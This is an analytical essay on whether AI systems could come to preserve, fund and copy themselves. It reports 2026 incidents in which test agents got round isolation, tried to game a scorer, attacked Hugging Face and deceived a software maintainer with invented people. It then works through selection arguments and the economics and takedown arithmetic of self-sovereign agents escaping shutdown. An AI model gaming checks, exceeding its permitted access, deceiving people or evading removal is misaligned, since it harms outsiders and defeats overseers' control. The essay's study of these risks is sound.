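The break-in of July 2026 was not scripted in this way. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular weakness and retrieve a secret string of characters. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

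OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents' main goal was to understand ExploitGym's scorer, the automatic program that decides whether an agent has passed. Stealing the answers seemed to matter less.

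The test's design explains this odd ambition. By its designers' estimate, 30–40% of ExploitGym's targets cannot be broken into in the intended way, and the instructions said that any other way would count as a failure. Following the instructions earns a pass when a task is possible, but an impossible task separates the two goals, as moving the coin did in CoinRun, and many agents then pursued the pass. They could soon produce the secret strings by other means, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they needed a way to make cheating look legitimate.

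On this reading, passing the test was a learned goal that had diverged from the assigned one, and breaking into Hugging Face was an instrumental goal. This reading is an inference, because Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

The agents that joined late may instead have been following what they took for instructions, since they received requests and assignments from other agents. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in some cases. For the late joiners, the attack may have been close to an assigned goal, but one assigned by another agent. Of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues say the agents realised that this was unethical and outside their task, but believed that it would help the others and were generally inclined to help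 their "peers". At least one agent refused, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes its reasoning, which described another agent's actions as malicious.

The counts in this investigation are more reliable than its account of motives. Wijk and colleagues had six days to study about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents involved ran on the same model. They found that the model's summaries often adopted the viewpoint of the agent being summarised, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also could not question the unreleased research model behind the other 95%.

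### Ten runs out of 122

Two weeks later, staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unexpected data leaving one of their hacking exercises. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs.

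In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

According to AISI, the agents did all this to complete the exercise. AISI hadn't told them to deceive anyone, but it hadn't prohibited deception either, because a prohibition had seemed unnecessary for models whose training is meant to make them behave acceptably. Their behavior can therefore be explained without assuming that they had learned a final goal that conflicted with the assigned one. They may have been pursuing what AISI had asked for, by means it would never have accepted. The ExploitGym instructions, by contrast, had excluded other methods from the start.

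Part of the cause was an error in the instructions, which in a number of runs led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended limits. But AISI says some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

### Playing the hacker

Nobody designed either of these exercises to tempt agents into attacking outsiders. AISI learned of its incident from a security alert, and its agents tried to deceive real people. These incidents make it harder than it was before July to argue that models behave badly only in stories that researchers wrote to make them do so.

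The settings were still unusual. Both exercises asked agents to hack, the developers' filters against hacking were off for at least some of the models, and many of the tasks were impossible or appeared to be. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The incidents weaken the claim that such behaviour occurs only in scenarios written to tempt the agent, but they do not show that it is common in ordinary use.

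The agents may also have been role-playing. An agent given a hacking exercise may play the part of a hacker, and may think that the maintainer it is writing to is part of the exercise. AISI has mixed evidence about what its agents believed, and cannot yet tell when they understood that their actions were real. If they thought everything was part of the exercise, their behaviour is poor evidence that they would deceive people they knew to be real.

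Even if the agents were playing a role, they had a goal on the behavioural definition. Hundreds of them worked towards the same end for days and changed their methods when one failed. An observer who assumed that they were trying to get past the scorer could have predicted much of what they did. If the goal belongs to a character the model is playing, rather than to the model itself, a change of instructions might be enough to remove it. Researchers could test which is the case by repeating AISI's exercise and telling some of the agents plainly that the people on the internet are real.

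### Agents that gave up their own runs

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* says that nobody has confirmed a case of an AI system resisting shutdown outside controlled research. The July incidents do not change that, because the agents involved broke rules to pass a test, and some were strikingly careless about whether they kept running.

Progress on the message board often depended on agents willing to run experiments that might ruin their own chances. Some of these agents crashed or ended their own runs, leaving useful information for others. An agent with a strong learned goal of staying in operation should have avoided such experiments. However, the agents that ran them often had little to lose. Other agents recruited volunteers from among those with little of their budget left. One recruiter, which did not mention survival, argued that its target had already lost any chance of a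 valid score.

These agents also had no intrinsic goal in the biological sense. A model's weights remain intact when a run ends, and passing ExploitGym does nothing to maintain them. Self-sacrifice alone would not rule out such a goal, since cells in an animal's body die for the good of the whole, and the whole message board could be regarded as the agent. The board had a division of labour, coordinators, and a purpose that no single member could have achieved. But it did not produce its own members. Many arrived because OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July, and activity fell sharply over the next two days as large numbers of runs ended.

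## Whether selection favours AI systems that preserve themselves

AI systems might one day produce other AI systems, which the agents on the July message board did not do. If those systems differed from one another, and the ones that kept themselves running left more copies, self-protective behaviour could become common even if no developer had trained it and no system had worked out that it was useful.

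Self-preservation here means behaviour that makes a system, or copies of it, more likely to keep existing. The definition doesn't require a system to be an agent, so a virus can meet it.

### Three conditions

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection, which Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, apply to AI:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ.
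2. Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents in ways that affect how many offspring they leave.
3. Differences in reproduction: some variants leave more offspring than others.

The conditions for natural selection don't require genes or cells, and Darwin applied the idea to languages. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) loosens the condition of inheritance to "retention", which requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones. Under this looser condition, a model trained from scratch counts as a descendant if its developers reuse an older model's design or data.

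| | Variation | Inheritance | Differences in reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Yes | Yes, through reused designs, data or weights | Yes, though developers and customers decide which ones to keep |
| Running copies of one model | Little, since they share the same weights; mostly in their notes and instructions | Only if a copy passes its notes on | Some run more often, but rarely because of how they differ |
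| Prompts | Yes, because people edit them | Yes, through copying and pasting | Yes, people copy some far more than others |
| AI companies | Yes | Partly, through staff, methods and imitation | Some grow and others close, but few have anything like offspring |

Running copies resemble most computer viruses, which Boudry and Friederich say multiply without any source of variation. Companies are more like empires, another of their marginal cases, which grow at different rates but don't clearly reproduce. Prompts fit the conditions for selection well, and developers already use this. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes methods that improve prompts and whole models through repeated cycles of variation and selection, with people setting the benchmark.

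Ordinary training fits the idea of selection less closely, although *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls it the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. Training repeatedly adjusts one set of weights, without needing a population of rivals, and it rewards a good score whether or not that leads to more copies.

### A 5% advantage

Suppose 1% of a population of AI agents belong to a variant that leaves 5% more copies per round than the others. The odds of picking the variant at random start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of 1.05 each round:

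odds after n rounds = 1.05ⁿ ÷ 99

If a variant starts at 1% of the population and grows 5% more than the rest each round, it reaches half the population after about 94 rounds (1.05ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.05). Another 94 rounds take it to 99%. The first 94 rounds would last more than two thousand years with human generations of 25 years, but about three months with one round a day. Hendrycks emphasises this difference because AI systems could pass through many generations in one human lifetime.

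The calculation is the same whatever gives the variant its advantage. The variant might spread because it hides well from engineers who want to delete it, or because it is good at spreadsheets and customers order more of it.

People can deliberately reverse the result. If they inspect the agents every round and delete 10% of the variant's copies, its growth factor relative to the others falls to 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945. After 94 rounds, only about one agent in 20,000 belongs to the variant. Deleting just under 5% each round would keep the variant's share constant.

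If inspectors also wrongly delete 6% of the ordinary agents, the factor becomes 1.05 × 0.90 ÷ 0.94, or about 1.005. The variant's share then grows again, but takes roughly 870 rounds to reach half. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses a more elaborate model, in which people can restore AI systems after failures or give extra resources to those whose behaviour they favour. It finds that if the accuracy with which people target this help falls below a threshold, selection favours no behaviour that benefits humans, even when the AI systems cannot restore themselves.

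### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues that selection will push AI towards selfishness:

1. Companies, armies and individuals will use many different AI agents.
2. People, and later AI systems, will copy or imitate the agents that do well.
3. Competition will lead people to adopt whatever gets results and to supervise it less.
4. Selfish agents will usually spread faster than agents that put human interests first.
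5. The most influential agents will therefore tend to be selfish.

An agent is "selfish" in this sense if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whatever it intends. Hendrycks gives the example of male lions that kill cubs fathered by rivals. The cubs' mother is then ready to mate again sooner, so the killers leave more offspring, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear.

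For AI, he imagines one company telling its agent never to break the law and another telling its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will sometimes get better results. A careful developer cannot solve this alone, because less careful rivals would take the market. He also expects some agents to convince their overseers that an off switch is a needless liability.

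The example of the two companies supports premise 3 better than premise 4. An agent that breaks the law to raise its owner's profits is following an assigned goal, and the owner is the selfish one. The agent might do this well and still switch off when told to. Hendrycks's comparison with web browsers has a similar problem, because Chrome spread by giving people what they wanted. It displaced Internet Explorer despite Microsoft's attempts to protect its browser, and rivals now imitate Chrome.

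Hendrycks's better point is that a product can spread because it *seems* useful, and that people can spread things that harm them, as they do with destructive ideologies.

### Bred like dogs

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds became meek and obedient as a result. A population is usually defined as domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems are domesticated in this sense, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw.

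They accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions partway through. He uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then predicts selfishness as if the selection were blind. Hendrycks had said the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. That is reasonable when asking whether evolution will occur, but not when asking which traits will evolve.

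AI development is also less Darwinian than biological evolution because engineers borrow ideas from rival systems, redesign whole systems at once, and have some idea of what a change will do.

Boudry and Friederich deny that market competition must undo all this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand safety. They admit that AI will be harder to regulate, since it can go wrong in many more ways than an aircraft or a nuclear reactor. AI failures can also be harder to notice than plane crashes, because a customer may never learn that a system has given bad advice.

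Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for being lethal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) predicts a milder problem, in which selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and sycophantic. The agreeable version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew fits this prediction.

Domestication can also favour some kinds of self-preservation. Customers would probably like an agent that restarts after a crash and keeps a backup of its work. Such an agent is better at keeping itself running, but it need not resist an order to stop.

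### What the breeder cannot see

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), who warn about "evolvable AI", doubt in *Reply to Boudry* that people can breed AI systems safely. They argue that people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genetics.

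Unlike dogs under selective breeding, an AI system might find out which traits people are selecting for. Dogs were also not bred to be cleverer than their owners, whereas selection on AI systems will probably favour greater cognitive capacity, which may weaken human control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where some of the work on evolvable AI took place.

Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system could hide its selfishness from the people selecting it, but they object that this assumes the selfishness is already there. For natural selection to produce it, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers noticing and acting.

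This is a good objection to the idea that selfishness originates through selection. However, training might give a system a slight tendency to keep itself running, much as Langosco and colleagues' maze agent learned to collect keys it didn't need. Selection could then spread that tendency if it gave any advantage and the tests missed it. In the example with the 5% advantage, the inspectors can delete only the copies they recognise as having the tendency.

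### Going feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if people lost control of how AI systems reproduce. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined millions of robots in a walled park fighting for control of a factory, which the winners use to make more robots like themselves. They would expect many generations of such a contest to produce AI systems that try to preserve themselves and resist being switched off.

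AI would need several things to get from today's breeding to anything like that park:

- **Copying without permission.** Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which current systems copied themselves, though a copy in a laboratory still has to find somewhere to run.
- **Differences that pass to the next copy.** Digital copying is almost perfect, so variation would have to come from elsewhere, for example from agents that rewrite their own instructions.
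- **Competition in which those differences matter.** Copies might compete for computing time or money.
- **Many rounds without effective human intervention.** Partial control could even make matters worse, because deleting the copies that are easy to find leaves the ones that are hard to find.

Müller and colleagues think deception could start this process by giving AI systems leverage over people, which the systems could use to gain the ability to replicate with inherited variation. Boudry replies that today's systems have always been fully domesticated. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, so they disagree mostly about how close the danger is.

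Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to measure this and to examine the whole system around a model. That seems right because an ordinary model could become part of an evolving population if the surrounding software copied and edited agents.

AI systems that escaped human control might plan their own successors, so selection among them would not necessarily be blind. Boudry and Friederich doubt that a superintelligent system would leave its future to trial and error. They are probably right, but a system that wanted its line to continue could deliberately build self-preservation into its successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will decide, at least initially, which AI systems get computing resources, and so which lineages grow.

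### Tools that want nothing

A more basic objection is that AI systems have no motivation to preserve themselves. Harvey (2024) argues that although deep learning's methods owe a good deal to cybernetics and research on artificial life, researchers have overwhelmingly framed AI's task as making tools for people. Tools have no agency or motivations of their own, so Harvey blames any danger of a "robot takeover" on the people who use them.

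Like the Human Progress essay, Boudry traces lasting drives to evolution. A gene has "interests" only because its effects influence how many copies of it there will be. He argues that a deployed language model has no such interests, because its future spread does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. This resembles the argument from precariousness, but Boudry bases it on reproduction rather than an organism's need to keep rebuilding itself.

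Boudry seems right about a single conversation, but less clearly about a line of models, because a company is more likely to keep and build on a model that users like. If flattering or misleading users makes a model more popular, it can affect which models have successors. People still control that process, but they may not know which traits they are selecting for.

Harvey's argument also concerns AI as people have built it so far. A lack of motivation would not stop selection from working, since a virus, as Boudry himself says, spreads without caring about anything. If selection did produce self-preserving AI, the behaviour might therefore appear long before anything that could be called a motive.

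### Programs that copy themselves

Programs that copy themselves can arise without anyone designing them. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that started with 131,072 random programs, each 64 characters long. Only ten of the 256 possible characters were instructions. In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could overwrite itself, and then separated the halves. The experiment did not reward copying.

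Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. Each such program writes itself over its partner, so one copy becomes two. Few of these programs seem to have been there from the start, because takeovers happened in only 3 of 1,000 runs that stopped after 128 rounds. When the researchers planted a self-copying program at the beginning, 22% of these short runs ended in a takeover.

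They concluded that copiers arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on this in a follow-up, *BFF*. They used a new method to detect copiers directly and found that the soup went through about 5 million programs before the first copier appeared. Drawing programs at random produced a copier after only about 450,000 programs, provided that half the characters were instructions. Interaction between programs was still necessary for a copier to spread.

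The result also depends on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, no copier appeared in billions of executions. The shortest one the researchers could write by hand was 60 characters long, and they suspect that length strongly affects whether a copier appears.

In another version of the experiment, the programs shared one long strip of memory and the computer started running code at random points. The self-copying programs that evolved tended to have a long stretch of useless code in front of the working part. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think this padding protected them, since starting in the middle of the working part usually caused an error. The padding also reduced how many copies they could make. This is a small case of self-protection that nobody designed, in programs that could not anticipate failure.

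The experiments leave out most of what makes the question hard for AI. The researchers supplied the copying instructions and the electricity, and nobody deleted copiers from the soup. An AI model is far too large to arise by chance, but it would not have to, because an agent could run a command that copies files. The experiments therefore show what can happen once copying is under way, but they help little in judging whether AI systems will begin to copy themselves.

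### Characters that spread by copy and paste

Some AI-generated text may already spread in a similar way. In 2025, Adele Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites while researching *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a version of the same survey, describes people posting on behalf of chatbot characters that claim to be sentient and are preoccupied with spirals and recursion.

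According to Lopez, these characters persuade users to promote certain interests, including "awakening" more such characters. Most cases seemed parasitic to Lopez, but many were fairly benign, and few involved psychosis. *Persona Parasitology* describes the characters as spreading between users and between models through "seeds" and "spores", and discusses what the comparison with parasites would predict.

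These characters could meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. The texts that bring them up differ, pasting one into another chat may produce a similar character, and people may paste some texts more often than others. A text that includes a request to pass it on could then become common, as chain letters do, and the character might reappear on another model after a company withdrew the original model.

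People do all the copying of these characters, but unlike in domestication, nobody is choosing which ones should exist a year from now. Boudry and Friederich class the mindless copying of rituals, superstitions and catchy songs as relatively blind evolution, and the spread of these characters seems to belong in the same category. Human involvement favours docility only if someone looks at what is spreading and decides whether to keep it.

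A comment on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggests that users may believe they are helping fellow sentient beings, which would be misguided altruism rather than parasitism. The two explanations are compatible, because a parasite can exploit its host's caring behaviour, as a cuckoo chick does when another bird raises it.

A more serious doubt is whether the characters inherit anything, since people talking to the same model might get similar characters without any copying. To test this, researchers could remove any request to pass the text on from one of the posted texts, then compare how far the original and edited versions spread among informed volunteers. If the original left no more copies than the edited version, the model would explain the resemblance better than selection among texts would.

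## Whether an AI agent could fund and copy itself

The chatbot characters on Reddit spread only while people keep pasting them into new chats. An agent that paid for its own computing and started its own copies would not need that help. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that no complete system like this exists yet, but calls it a near-term possibility.

They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that obtains and spends what it needs to keep operating, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces, without ongoing human participation. It has four properties:

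- Operational independence: it carries out tasks without a person supervising in real time.
- Resource autonomy: it obtains enough money or computing to continue without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move to other computers or restart on them, so no single actor can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its strategies or tools when conditions change.

None of these requires the agent to have goals of its own. Qu and colleagues consider only agents that pursue an objective chosen by their developer, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, and never rewrite it.

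They describe four levels on the way to full self-sovereignty:

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Works over many steps, using a sponsor's accounts, computing and money | The sponsor ends the program or withdraws its access |
| 2. Self-funding | Holds and spends money, and earns at least what it costs to run | Whoever hosts it shuts it down, however much money it has |
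| 3. Replicating | Starts copies that carry on its work | Removals outpace new copies, or conditions change and it cannot adapt |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revises its own strategies and code, tests the changes and reverses bad ones | Losses or removals outpace its ability to adapt |

An agent does not have to reach these levels in order. A computer virus copies itself without earning money, because other people pay for the computers it runs on. An agent that stole computing power could also copy itself without funding itself.

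### Thirty-two dollars a week

An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected revenue over some period at least covers its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ model + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

Here E[R] is the average revenue the agent can expect. The costs are "model" for running the language model, "cloud" for renting computers and storage, and "retries" for work wasted on failures.

Qu and colleagues cite two figures that give a rough idea of the sums involved. One agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. A different system, MiniMax M2.5, reportedly costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations. An agent with that income and that running cost would spend $168 to run for a full week and have $32 left for everything else. If failed attempts added a fifth to its model bill, or $33.60, it would lose money.

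The $200 figure comes from a LinkedIn post by the agent's builder, and the $1 figure comes from the company that makes the model. The combined agent is hypothetical, and its surplus could easily be larger. If it could write the same posts in 50 hours and switch itself off for the rest of the week, its model bill would fall to $50. But the posts earned only about ten cents each, and only because a platform was willing to pay for them. Qu and colleagues say that researchers still lack comprehensive benchmarks that measure an agent's revenue and costs together.

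Breaking even on average does not guarantee survival either. Suppose an agent ends each week $100 richer or $100 poorer, with equal probability. Sooner or later, a run of bad weeks will use up its savings. If the chance of a good week is 60%, the agent gains $20 a week on average, but starting with $100, it still has a 2/3 chance of eventually going broke (0.4 ÷ 0.6). Starting with $500 would cut that to about 13%, or (2/3)⁵. Qu and colleagues expect such an agent to keep a reserve, but their condition doesn't set a minimum size for it.

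### A growing line can still die out

The condition for Level 3 concerns rates. A line of copies can last if new copies start faster than people remove them:

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown)

Suppose each copy of an agent makes a new copy every five days on average, and people remove 10% of the existing copies each day, so a copy lasts ten days on average. The expected number of copies then doubles about once a week and grows about 20-fold in 30 days.

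That average includes some very large lines and many that have already died out. In a simple birth-death model, every copy faces these same chances independently of the others. The first thing to happen to a single copy is twice as likely to be copying as removal. Let q be the probability that a line begun by one copy eventually dies out. Either someone removes the copy before it reproduces, or there are now two copies and both of their lines have to die out:

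q = 1/3 + (2/3)q²

The solutions are 1/2 and 1, and the smaller one applies when copying is faster than removal. So half of these lines die out, even though the condition holds. A line with ten copies has only about a one in a thousand chance of dying out (0.5¹⁰), so removing a copy early helps far more than removing one later. If people could raise the removal rate to 0.2 a day, every line would eventually die out, whatever its size.

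The two conditions also affect each other, because copies cost money. Suppose a new copy needs $168 in advance for a week's model costs, and its parent saves $32 a week. The parent would need more than five weeks to pay for one copy, so it would make about 0.027 copies a day instead of 0.2. The line would shrink unless copies lasted longer than 37 days on average. Copies might also compete for the same income. Two agents sharing the $200 from the blog posts would together lose $136 a week, before any other costs.

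In practice, removals would not be independent either. Qu and colleagues allow an agent to buy its answers from a commercial model service. Such an agent copies only its own software and notes, while the weights stay with the company selling the service. If the company identified the line of copies, it could cut them all off at once.

### Can an agent earn a living?

The Remote Labor Index (2025) tests agents' earning power on freelance projects of the kind people do on the website Upwork, including animation, game development and architectural design. Qu and colleagues cite it both for and against their case. They first use it to show that agents can complete such projects, and later report that leading agents such as Manus succeeded in only about 2.5% of them. Both statements can be true, since that is about one project in 40. The score dates from 2025, so it is a poor guide to what agents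 can do now.

An agent could be profitable even with a low success rate. If each attempt cost $2 and a successful project paid $100, an agent that succeeded once in 40 attempts would spend $80 and make a $20 profit. Finding customers willing to hire it after 39 rejections would be harder than covering its costs.

Some agents already control money. Truth Terminal is a chatbot that manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun is a project in which agents reproduce and compete. Qu and colleagues count these as partial versions of the agents they describe. Most have a single source of income, usually "meme coins" (cryptocurrencies based on jokes). A change in one platform's policy could end that income. The income also probably depends on novelty, which later agents could not all share.

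Qu and colleagues also expect problems when small errors build up over long jobs and when agents that modify themselves lose abilities. They doubt that larger models alone will solve these problems. Judging by the attack on Hugging Face, the buildup of errors may already have become less of a problem by July 2026, at least for hacking. But OpenAI was paying for those agents' computing, so they didn't have to make a profit.

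Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, expects self-funding agents to do some online gig work. But he thinks competition among them would push the pay down until it barely covered their costs. By the arithmetic above, they would then have no money left to copy themselves. He expects many agents to turn to crime because it sometimes pays better.

Qu and colleagues describe a similar drift. An agent built to increase revenue through honest work might find that fraud brings in more, and then get better at fraud by observing what succeeds. This would be a case of reward mis-specification, because the developer rewarded revenue regardless of how the agent earned it. They think good alignment training would make the drift less likely but would not rule it out.

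An agent could also hire people. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform on which agents pay people to do physical tasks. Hiring people would let an agent take on more kinds of work, but it would make "without human participation" a less accurate description, because the agent would still depend on people, though not on any particular person.

The evidence on copying is harder to connect to the second condition. The laboratory experiments that Müller and colleagues cited show that an agent can copy itself at least once. They do not measure how quickly agents would make new copies if each copy had to pay for itself, or how quickly copies would be removed. Those rates depend on prices, how closely hosting companies watch their customers, and how hard anyone looks for the copies.

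### Rogue, persistent and sovereign

Ball distinguishes rogue agents from sovereign ones. A sovereign agent pays its own bills, and its weights are not all in one place where a person could switch it off. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were rogue, because they acted without any human's knowledge or approval. They were not sovereign, because their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, which somebody could have unplugged as a last resort.

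An agent can also be sovereign without being rogue. For example, an agent with no owner might sell translations, pay for its own computing, obey the law and do nothing that anyone objects to. Ball's version of sovereignty is stricter than that of Qu and colleagues in one respect, because it excludes an agent that rents its model from a company and so remains under that company's control.

In November 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report by Ben Hayum that makes a similar distinction. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) summarises the report as saying that the next big risk comes more from agents that never stop than from agents that go rogue during a task. According to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie*, a Romanian account of the report, Hayum calls the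 agents behind the summer's incidents "persistent" and reserves "sovereign" for those that pursue their own survival independently of human oversight. Sovereign agents could obtain computing power, copy themselves across networks and resist attempts to stop them.

Hayum gives three ways in which an agent might become sovereign:

1. Someone tells it to survive.
2. Someone gives it a task so long or so difficult that it never finishes.
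3. It concludes that staying in existence is the best way to accomplish its mission.

Survival is an assigned goal in the first case and an instrumental one in the other two. In the second case it becomes instrumental by accident, because a system whose work is never done always has a reason to keep running. None of the three requires an intrinsic goal in the biological sense, or even a learned goal of survival. The first is the easiest to bring about, since it takes only one person and one instruction.

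The report cites Conway, a platform launched in February 2026, whose developers claimed to have built an AI that could earn its own resources, reproduce and evolve without human intervention. According to Digi24, Hayum says agents' abilities were limited at the time but have advanced considerably since. A developer's claim is weak evidence that such a system works, though it strongly suggests that people want to build one.

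Hayum's worst case is an irreversible loss of control. He argues that if sovereign agents built resilient, decentralised and untraceable infrastructure, there would be no way left to stop them. This is close to true by definition, and the difficult question is how likely agents are to build such infrastructure.

*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) uses the word "sovereign" in another sense. It defines "agentic sovereignty" as an agent's capacity to persist, act and control resources in a way that nobody can override, and traces this capacity less to the agent's intelligence than to the infrastructure it runs on. A simple program might be sovereign on a network that nobody could switch off, as long as it had money to keep running, even though a much more intelligent program on an ordinary rented server would not be.

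### Ball's case for inevitability

Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents possible, whereas Ball calls them inevitable. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. The abilities an agent needs to sustain itself are mostly ones that customers want, or ones that come with greater intelligence and longer tasks.
2. A capable agent with a distant goal may find it rational to hold on to its money, computing and copies, because losing them would frustrate the goal.
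3. Nobody can impose good alignment on every AI company in the world.
4. Some people intend to release self-sovereign agents deliberately.
5. Sooner or later, such agents will therefore exist.

Premise 2 repeats the instrumental convergence argument and has the same weakness, which is that an agent can have a reason to do something without doing it. Ball notes that the July agents neither copied their weights nor tried to obtain replacement computing. Premise 4 is stronger because it doesn't depend on a theory of what goals machines will have. Ball says he has met people, some well-resourced, who told him they plan to release swarms of these agents. Some see it as performance art, while others are convinced that mere mathematics can never be unsafe.

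All this makes it very likely that somebody will try, but an attempt lasts only if it meets the two conditions. Suppose each release starts with one copy, and copies multiply twice as fast as people remove them. Each release then has a 50% chance of dying out, but the chance that ten independent releases all die out is only about one in a thousand, so it is fair to call lasting agents "inevitable" in that situation. If people remove copies faster than new ones start, even a thousand releases will all die out eventually. Determined hobbyists therefore make lasting self-sovereign agents nearly certain only if the agents can already meet both conditions.

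Ball is unsure how common such agents will become. He can imagine a future in which operating independently isn't very profitable and they are comparatively few, and another in which they multiply on an enormous scale. He calls the cost of computing the only limit on replication intrinsic to AI, and says people will have to create most of the others.

His best reply would be that the conditions would have to stay unfavourable for ever, while models keep getting cheaper and more capable. Qu and colleagues add that an agent might earn enough from one narrow trade or an occasional good month. But cheaper models also help an agent's competitors. A company could sell the same work using an ordinary agent on the same model, without having to save for copies or worry about removal. If the market price falls to what that agent costs to run, a self-sovereign agent doing honest work has no surplus.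 This argument doesn't apply to crime, where most companies would not compete.

### Would anyone build one on purpose?

Qu and colleagues consider the objection that developers have little reason to build something they cannot control. They reply that agents often fail because a platform suspends their accounts or changes its rules, so an agent that depends less on any one platform should earn more. This gives developers a reason to make an agent independent of platforms, but not of themselves, since they presumably want the money it earns.

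Qu and colleagues' discussion of who owns the earnings supports this distinction. Copies could each keep everything they earn, pay into one shared account, or keep enough for their own needs and pass on part of the rest as a tax. Qu and colleagues expect the shared and taxed arrangements to come first because they pay the developer. With a shared account, the developer can still hinder all the copies by withdrawing the money. The first commercially successful versions may therefore not be fully self-sovereign, and a version that is may have to come from people who don't mind losing control of it.

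Qu and colleagues also answer the objection that governments, hosting companies and the threat of lawsuits will prevent such agents. They say that central control affects how common the agents are, not whether they exist, and that legal liability does little to deter people who are anonymous or malicious. This claim is probably right but fairly weak. Laws against counterfeiting have not eliminated forged banknotes, but forgeries are rare enough for shops to accept cash. Qu and colleagues reply that rare things can still do a lot of damage, and give early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) as examples.

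A reader commenting on Ball's essay disputes inevitability on different grounds. The reader finds it outrageous that people at AI companies keep calling the danger inevitable, as if they could stop creating it only when someone else made them. This objection is mainly about responsibility, but it also matters for the prediction. Ball writes that there is "probably nothing we could have ever done" to avoid the outcome, yet his first premise is about what companies choose to sell. Premises about commercial incentives cannot support so strong a conclusion, because laws can change those incentives.

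Hayum takes the middle position that governments should try to prevent sovereign agents but also prepare in case prevention fails. According to Digi24, his eight recommendations include secure environments for testing such agents and new laws to strengthen identity checks, cybersecurity and payment systems. Better identity and payment checks could make it harder for an agent to earn and spend money, and better cybersecurity would leave it with less to steal. Hayum also wants people who release sovereign agents to be liable for the harm the agents cause.

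Hayum and Ball disagree most clearly about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Hayum wants the United States to lead international efforts to limit their release. Ball, who has his own proposals for living with self-sovereign agents, thinks a ban would not solve the problem and that wider access to such models might help people defend themselves. A limit could at best keep these agents from getting the most capable future models, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people already have.

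## Whether AI could maintain its hardware without people

A self-sovereign agent that covers its own costs still pays people to keep it running. Part of its server rent goes to the technicians who replace failed chips, and part of its electricity bill goes to the crews who mend power lines after a storm. Both groups rely on people who make chips and transformers, and on miners who dig up copper and quartz. If all these people stopped working, the agent would eventually stop too, however much money it had.

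In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) asks when AI could survive without people. She calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes the chips the systems run on, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that maintain that industry.

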